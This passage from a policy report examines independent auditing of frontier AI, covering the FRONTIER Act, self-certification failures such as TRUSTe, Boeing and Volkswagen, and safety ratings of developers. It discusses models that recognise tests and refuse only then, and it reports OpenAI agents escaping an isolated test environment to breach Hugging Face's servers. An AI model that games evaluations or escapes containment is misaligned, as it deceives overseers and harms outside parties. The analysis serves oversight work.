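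The administration added dates to the pledge on 3 December, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December the companies are to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce how they will put their controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make the pledge easier to check than it was in September, but a company could meet them all without publishing its standards, the auditor's instructions or any results.

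The White House has been even less open about its own testing of models. An executive order of 2 June gave the administration 60 days to write a framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. Developers could volunteer to submit models up to 30 days ahead. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through a draft on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

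The review is officially voluntary, but companies may feel pressure to take part. In June the government had effectively taken two Anthropic models off the market by imposing export controls, and then worked with Anthropic on security before making them available again. A company that remembers this might submit its next model even if no law requires it. The public can't learn much from hearing that a model was reviewed, because it doesn't know what the reviewers test or what result would worry them.

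Twenty-eight organisations asked the president on 9 September to release the framework, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of it, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure published. They argued that secrecy would damage public trust and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, who wouldn't know the rules their largest rivals had seen. They added that Congress needed the framework while working on its own legislation.

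The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish the list of dangers, the thresholds and the rules for what happens after a bad result. This is a reasonable compromise, similar to the tiered disclosure that some companies already practise.

### Federal bills on independent verification

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows its introduction on 23 July 2026 and its referral to two House committees that day. The bill sets three levels of duty for developers of models above 10²⁶ operations:

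| Developer | Size, over the past three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents to the government |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a framework, with a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough |

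The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. The licensed verifier is the main novelty, because it addresses companies that promise too little. The invented company from the previous section tests its models on 120 network-intrusion tasks and won't release a model that completes 24 or more. A compliance auditor would check that the company ran the test and obeyed the result. A licensed verifier would also ask whether 24 is a sensible limit and whether 120 tasks are enough. A new official in the Department of Commerce would license the verifiers and set minimum requirements for frameworks.

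Verifiers would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften a finding before officials read it. The company would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days. If a federal or participating state official thought the company had cut too much, the Commerce official would have to review the redactions. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a year-long breach could cost up to $365 million.

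The bill's definition of "good enough" may be harder to apply. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $10 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, so a verifier that valued each life at $10 million would put the expected harm at $10 billion, equal to the benefit. The model would pass if the verifier instead put the chance at one in 2,000, and fail if it put the chance at one in 500. Nobody can currently estimate such chances anywhere near that precisely.

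The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, one disaster could bankrupt a verifier, and few organisations might want the work. But a careless verifier would owe the victims nothing. The main remaining threat to a verifier is losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

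King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, because licensed verifiers can change their methods as models change. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted this kind of verification, also welcomed it but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. The current draft would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only if the risk was imminent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill does little to establish an office for the new Commerce official, who would have to license verifiers, write several sets of rules, review incident reports and advise on emergencies.

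In October 2026 Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could block a model first and defend the order afterwards. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

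The FRONTIER Act would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier safety. With strong verifiers, it would give the public something that no state now offers. But if Congress weakened the verifiers and kept the override, the public could lose the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

### Whether outside audits should be compulsory

Americans were arguing about compulsory audits well before these bills. *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, draws on submissions from companies, unions and researchers. The union federation AFL-CIO considered voluntary evaluations insufficient. Another respondent warned that the market, if it had any effect, would probably reward lax audits. GovAI, a research organisation, wanted outside audits of the most general models and their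 developers, before and after release.

Opponents replied that auditors had no agreed standards to apply. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, called compulsory audits premature, and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted companies to assess themselves. OpenAI argued that voluntary commitments should be enough, at least for matters such as pre-release testing. NTIA took these objections seriously but favoured required evaluations "where warranted", and thought the costs were manageable.

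OpenAI has since changed its position considerably. In September 2026 it endorsed a plan for compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups objected to its effects on liability, standards and open-source work. The largest developers' support is welcome, but they can afford audits more easily than their rivals and would rather deal with one federal law than many state ones.

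The lack of standards is still a serious objection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Illinois will require its auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", yet OpenAI said last month that no standards exist for the outside evaluations it had just arranged. Auditors can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept the logs and followed its own release procedure. Judging whether those tests make a catastrophe unlikely requires science that doesn't yet exist, so the case for requiring compliance audits now is stronger than the case for requiring verdicts on safety.

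Compliance audits also depend on good records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late if companies don't keep records as events happen. An auditor who arrives months after a release can't easily reconstruct why the company approved it.

Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. In its submission to NTIA, the US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". An audit costing $500,000 would be 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company that the Illinois audit rule covers. Auditing a frontier developer will probably cost more, since it needs scarce experts and may take months, but ten times as much would still be only 1%. The same rule would be much harder on a start-up with revenue of $5 million, which is a good reason for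 the thresholds.

A shortage of auditors could harm competition more than their fees. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the opinion newsletter Amuse on X warns that a handful of approved assessors could become a bottleneck for newer companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that newly qualified as very large could have as little as 90 days to hire a licensed verifier. If there were three verifiers and each could handle two developers, the seventh developer might break the law because no verifier was available. The bill would have a federal watchdog report on the market every year, but it gives such a developer no obvious relief in the meantime.

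Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, thinks private audits are not enough and wants compulsory government review of the most advanced models, according to the same newsletter. Government reviewers wouldn't depend on the developers for their income, and could draw on secret intelligence about who might misuse a model. But the government would need to hire experts, whom AI companies can pay far more. The public would also need to see the reviewers' criteria and at least a summary of their findings. The White House has so far declined to provide these for its own framework.

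## How self-certification fails

Where nobody requires an outside audit, firms mostly vouch for themselves. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the failures of this practice in other industries. Some of those failures were serious, and they had different causes, so a remedy for one may not prevent another.

Most of the schemes that failed involved an outside body, such as a certifier, a city agency or an aviation regulator, but it took the firm's word at a step that turned out to matter.

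### Seals that attract the worst firms

In the early years of online shopping, shoppers had little way of knowing which websites would misuse their personal details. TRUSTe, a certification body founded by a group of companies, charged websites up to $7,999 a year to display its privacy seal. It relied mainly on applicants' own assessments of their practices. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation.

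A seal should reassure visitors only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether they do, using data from the company SiteAdvisor on about half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed programs from the sites on a virtual computer and scanned them for spyware. Edelman compared the results with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a smaller rival, BBBOnline.

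| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal | BBBOnline seal | No BBBOnline seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 | 284 | 515,898 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 | 3 | 13,196 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing the seal should have lowered a visitor's confidence that the site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%.

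This is the adverse selection that Brundage and colleagues worry about in AI. If the certifier barely checks, a dubious site can get the seal as easily as an honest one. TRUSTe's membership also seems to have got worse over time. By Edelman's count, none of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. (The 2006 figure is below 5.4% because it includes less popular sites.) Edelman had no data on sites' past behaviour, and assumed that any site that was untrustworthy later had always been untrustworthy.

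The study has other weaknesses. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also tested for practices that TRUSTe allowed, such as one member's sign-up form that led to 485 emails a week. The results therefore show that the seal was a poor guide to what most visitors cared about, but not that members broke TRUSTe's rules. Complex sites also have more ways to fail an automated test. When Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the difference shrank but remained statistically significant.

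TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful one first had to change something. This suggests that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that it turned away the right applicants. It was also reluctant to punish members. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had revoked only two seals in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require any change from a member.

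BBBOnline was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 members in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected if the seal were unrelated to trustworthiness. That difference could easily be due to chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, members appeared less trustworthy than non-members, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either. The study is therefore much better evidence that lax seals fail than that stricter ones work. BBBOnline was also slow to check applicants. It built up a backlog, issued only 631 certificates and later stopped accepting new applicants.

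### Renewals without a check

TRUSTe's website said that it recertified every company with a seal each year, but the FTC alleged in November 2014 that it had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe's chief executive expressed regret but called the problems isolated and said the company had carried out the reviews in most cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

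TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review. In March 2015, the FTC approved the final order, which prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC, 2015).

Stricter checks when sites joined would not have prevented this, because a site can deserve its seal at first and change its practices three years later. Visitors couldn't tell whether anyone had done the review, because the seal looked the same either way. Linking each seal to the date and findings of the latest review would have helped, as would having someone other than TRUSTe inspect a sample of the files.

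### Firms that decide whether the rule applies

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. The head of the city agency that enforces it testified that the law bans the use of an automated hiring tool that hasn't had a bias audit within the past year (Mayuga, 2025, *Impact of Automation on the New York City Workforce*). Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

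But the employer first decides whether its tool counts. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and honestly give opposite answers, depending on how much their recruiters rely on it.

*Null Compliance* (2024) examines how employers responded. Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to act as job seekers in the autumn of 2023. The students searched each employer's website and its pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the employers came from a list of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

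The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs didn't count or posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell a firm that breaks the rule from one that is exempt. When they asked the employers directly, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

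The audits that employers did publish looked reassuring. They measured bias by the impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a common American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were that low.

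In interviews for a companion study, however, people in the industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they couldn't establish why. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid a low ratio, but publishing one could help someone sue for discrimination, so an employer may consider it safer not to publish. If employers mostly publish good results, the published audits are weak evidence of how hiring tools perform in general.

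Even a published ratio can mislead. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and they warn that missing data about applicants could hide low ratios. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.84. It also rejects 20 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women, the tool actually advanced 42 of 120 women, or 35%, and the true ratio is 0.70.

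Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though the law may not cover much of that software. The city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers overwrote the previous year's audit when they posted a new one.

The city's enforcement didn't make up for these gaps. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined two years of it and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring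 tools, 75% never reached the agency. This is a serious flaw because the agency relies on complaints, and applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about.

The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. If the city caught only one violation in 17, the expected penalty for a year-long violation would be at most about $32,000. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so it may catch more violations.

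State laws on frontier AI leave less room for this, because they apply above set amounts of computing power and revenue. But under the safety frameworks, a company may still judge for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring any firm that claims an exemption to publish the claim and its reasons. A firm with neither an audit nor a published claim would then be breaking the rule, and investigators could check whether a published claim was true.

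### Checks delegated to the manufacturer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new airliner in the United States, but it doesn't have enough staff to examine every part. So it authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to do certification work on its behalf. The FAA is supposed to hand over well-understood, low-risk items and stay directly involved with new or safety-critical ones.

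In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing itself (32%), and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%), according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff wrote the report after two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

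Both crashes involved MCAS, new flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, which was faulty in each crash, and it forced the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought it. As in New York, the firm's own judgement determined how closely others would look. Boeing hadn't classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny.

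In 2016 one of the authorised employees asked within Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. The employee didn't tell the FAA, and no rule required it. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, and the pilot considered the delay catastrophic. Boeing didn't have to share that result with the FAA either.

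The authorised employees acted for the regulator but depended on Boeing for their careers. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of them reported experiencing "undue pressure". The FAA already knew about the conflict of interest. Its 2015 settlement with Boeing had barred the two most senior people in the programme from advocating for the company. Boeing initially paid $12 million under that settlement, which also covered many production problems, while its gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion.

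The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An auditor who checked only whether everyone had followed the procedure could have passed the plane. The inspector general also found that the programme's structure did not ensure that the authorised employees were independent enough. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations are still listed as open.

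Delegation has a much better record than these crashes suggest. The FAA has relied on it for more than 50 years, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. A manufacturer's engineers usually know its planes better than any regulator could. Poor design and commercial pressure also contributed to the 737 MAX crashes.

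This makes delegation easier to defend for a familiar component than for a new one. Much of what matters in a frontier AI model is new, and its developers are still working out how to test it. If a government did let an AI company's staff certify models on its behalf, it should at least require those staff to report safety concerns directly to the regulator and protect them when they do.

### Passing the test without meeting its purpose

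A firm can also take every required test and still cheat. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test. During a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody needs to steer. The software used clues like these to turn the emission controls fully on for the test and weaken them afterwards. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

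American regulators let carmakers run most certification tests themselves, but the main weakness in the Volkswagen case was the test procedure. An honest outside laboratory following it would have passed the cars too. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by attaching portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

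AI auditors have a similar problem, because some models, including Gemini 4 Argon, can sometimes tell when someone is testing them. Nobody has to program this deliberately, as Volkswagen did. A model may learn to recognise tests during training, because test questions often look artificial. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently, but auditors have to consider the possibility.

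A hypothetical model gives dangerous help in 5% of the real conversations in which someone asks for it. It recognises 90% of tests and always refuses in those, but in the other 10% it behaves as it does in real conversations. In 1,000 tests, an auditor would see about five dangerous answers instead of 50, and so measure a rate of 0.5% (5% × 10%) instead of 5%. Running 100,000 tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.5%.

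Auditors could examine a sample of the model's ordinary use, with protection for users' privacy, much as a car can be tested on real roads. They could also build tests from real tasks and check how often the model appears to recognise them as tests. But ordinary use may contain few of the rarest and worst requests, and a model that recognises a test may not mention it.

Self-certification makes the problem worse, because the company chooses the tests and decides whether to mention signs of awareness. A company could truthfully report the 0.5% but leave out those signs, which readers would need to know about to interpret the figure. An outside auditor with access to the full test records would have a chance of finding them.

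### When self-certification makes sense

Self-certification is quick and cheap, and it leaves the judgement to the people who know the product best. A small certifier that tries to check every applicant properly can build up a backlog, as BBBOnline did. In a field with few qualified auditors, requiring an outside audit of every product could delay harmless products and occupy experts who should be examining dangerous ones.

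Suppose 1,000 firms sell AI tools that sort customers' emails, and 50 of the tools break the rules. Each of the 50 causes €20,000 of harm before customers complain and the firm fixes it, so the total harm is €1 million. Auditing all 1,000 tools at €10,000 each would cost €10 million, so it would be better to let the firms certify themselves. But if each of the 50 caused €10 million of harm, the total would be €500 million, and audits that prevented even a tenth of it would be well worth the cost.

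How well self-certification works depends on the size of the harm, whether customers can see a failure for themselves, and whether the firm can put it right. Most people will notice if a sorting tool loses their emails, but an applicant rejected by a biased tool may never find out why. The rule also has to be specific enough that a false declaration is clearly false. Someone has to inspect a sample of firms afterwards, which requires firms to keep their records. The penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught also has to exceed what a firm saves by cheating.

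The EU's AI Act relies on self-certification more than its reputation suggests. Most providers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, can assess themselves through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark that European products carry, and keeps the documents for ten years in case the authorities ask for them. An outside body must help assess some biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, if the provider hasn't fully applied official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often require an outside assessment.

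This is much stronger than a signature alone. A provider has to prepare evidence before selling the system, and national authorities can demand that evidence, investigate and impose fines. But the Act shares a weakness with Local Law 144. A provider may conclude that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The loophole is smaller than New York's, because the provider has to document that conclusion and can't use the exception for systems that profile people. Whether it stays small will depend on how often the authorities read the documents.

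Internal control is poorly suited to hiring and credit scoring, because the people these systems harm often cannot see what went wrong. The drafters chose it because there were few qualified assessors and many systems to cover. As a sensible compromise, authorities could inspect a random sample of these systems every year, publish the failure rate, and require outside assessment for any category with a high rate.

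A frontier developer's own word is good enough for facts that outsiders can easily check, such as the date of a framework or the number of reports published. It is much weaker support for a claim that a model won't help someone build a biological weapon, because the evidence is mostly secret and the first visible failure could be a catastrophe that no fine could undo.

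## What public scrutiny can and cannot catch

Once a company publishes its framework, journalists, academics and campaign groups can compare it with earlier versions, with rival companies' frameworks and with what the company then does, and report any gaps they find. For their reports to have an effect, someone with power over the company has to react, such as a large customer, an investor, a legislator or a state attorney general.

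In one case from 2025, outsiders reported that a company had departed from its own safety framework, but the company didn't back down. In August, xAI, which develops the Grok models, published a framework with an unusually clear rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. Outsiders could catch this only because xAI had published a threshold to compare with the score. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks such departures, mentions no customer, investor or regulator who made xAI reconsider.

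How a company will react to public scrutiny is the least predictable step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that companies tend to respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. A developer with plenty of applicants and no regulator can more easily ignore a bad rating.

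### Grading the companies

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), last published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, hopes that visible, comparable grades will put reputational pressure on companies. Up to 3 June, its staff gathered evidence on nine developers from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of the nine answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks.

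Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then gave the companies letter grades. They graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that it struggles to tell bad practice from poor disclosure. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the experts behind a C agreed or were far apart. Small differences between companies mean little. The report gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard and a C+ in its text, for the same 2.28 points. A few indicators measure cooperation or opinion more than safety, such as whether a company answered the institute's survey or endorsed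 a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the Index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some indicators may well be a poor fit for a company that lets users download and modify its models, but Mistral could still write a safety framework. It promised to do so at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 and hasn't yet.

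Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, and in much more detail. They work or have worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how to manage risks from AI. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept and whether it has an executive in charge of risk. They gave each framework between 0% and 100% on each criterion, then took a weighted average for the overall score.

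The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They include partial credit, so they aren't the share of criteria that each company met. A framework that combined the best existing passage on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could score much higher by borrowing from their rivals. On governance, it would have scored 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

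Five developers appear in both ratings:

| Developer | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks only | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |

The largest disagreement is over Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind is well ahead in the Index, which also counts research and testing. It loses that lead when only written commitments count, because its framework often describes what the company "may" do.

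Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone who disagrees with a score can look up the relevant passage. But a company gets credit for promising an outside audit even if the auditor turns out to be incompetent. A single researcher did the first round of scoring for three of the four groups of criteria, although two others reviewed everything. Three team members had helped write the benchmark they were scoring against. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. The team disclosed this, but it would have been better for someone else to score G42.

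The ratings from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute are also not independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts chose the grades. If SaferAI overlooked something important, it could be missing from both ratings.

### Departures and the companies' replies

Ratings mostly cover what companies promise. To find a broken promise, somebody has to follow individual releases closely, and the company usually has an answer ready when challenged.

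In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having High capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, two outside commentators who studied the wording, found it unambiguous.

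The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for fresh evaluations when an update materially increases performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier ones applied. The spokesperson later added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, which is plausible but unproven.

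In both cases outsiders could spot the problem and get a reply, but they couldn't settle the dispute. OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written itself, so settling that dispute would have required someone with the authority to rule on what the framework meant. Google was relying on tests that nobody outside the company could read, and an auditor with access to the test records could have resolved that dispute quickly.

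A company can also avoid breaking a rule by loosening it first. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios put this finding in the headline of *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so it at least reached people outside the field.

Anthropic has defended its policy change more openly than most. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky didn't believe that Anthropic had given in to this pressure. But a rule that severely penalises an honest test result can corrupt the test, so replacing it is not always a retreat. Outsiders who see only the two versions of the policy can't easily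 tell whether the change is a retreat or a repair.

### California's case against OpenAI

A state attorney general can sue a company, which is a stronger response than publishing a bad grade. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and the company's public statements about its safety.

OpenAI had disclosed the attack on 21 July. Its AI agents escaped from a testing environment meant to be isolated from the internet, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents worked together for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

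The state makes two claims. The first is unfair competition, which in California covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies and ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. The second is public nuisance, which means harming or endangering a considerable number of people. The state argues that careless testing put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk.

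No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with misaligned models, including detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. OpenAI also said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General, who disagrees and describes OpenAI's replies to subpoenas as a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

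OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the case, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be far larger if the court counted every customer who was misled. The state also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter much more to the company.

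The deception claim concerns public assurances in general, so a company could face a similar case over a blog post even if it had never published a framework. But the alleged mismatch came to light because the agents attacked a company that noticed, not because of public scrutiny.

### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

This lawsuit, and state laws that fine companies for breaking their frameworks, could lead corporate lawyers to recommend vague promises, because a company can be sued over any specific one. If companies take that advice, laws meant to make frameworks enforceable could leave outsiders with less to check.

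*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on how frameworks have changed. It compares 12 pairs of successive versions from seven developers, matching each commitment in the older version to its counterpart in the newer one. A change counts as material if it alters what the commitment covers, when it applies, who has to act, how firm it is, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the binding text.

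Frameworks have been getting looser, but fear of fines under California's SB 53 is unlikely to explain all of the loosening, because about half of the weakenings (113 of 230) came before the law took effect in January 2026. The share of weakenings was 78% in revisions before that date and 72% in revisions after it. OpenAI's April 2025 revision, which came before the law passed, weakened 30 commitments and strengthened two. Meta's 2026 revision weakened 11, strengthened 13 and added 57. There are too few revisions to estimate the law's effect with any confidence, and companies may have prepared for it in advance.

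Competition is probably another cause. Anthropic cited its competitors' conduct as a reason for promising less on its own. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, and Google DeepMind added a similar provision.

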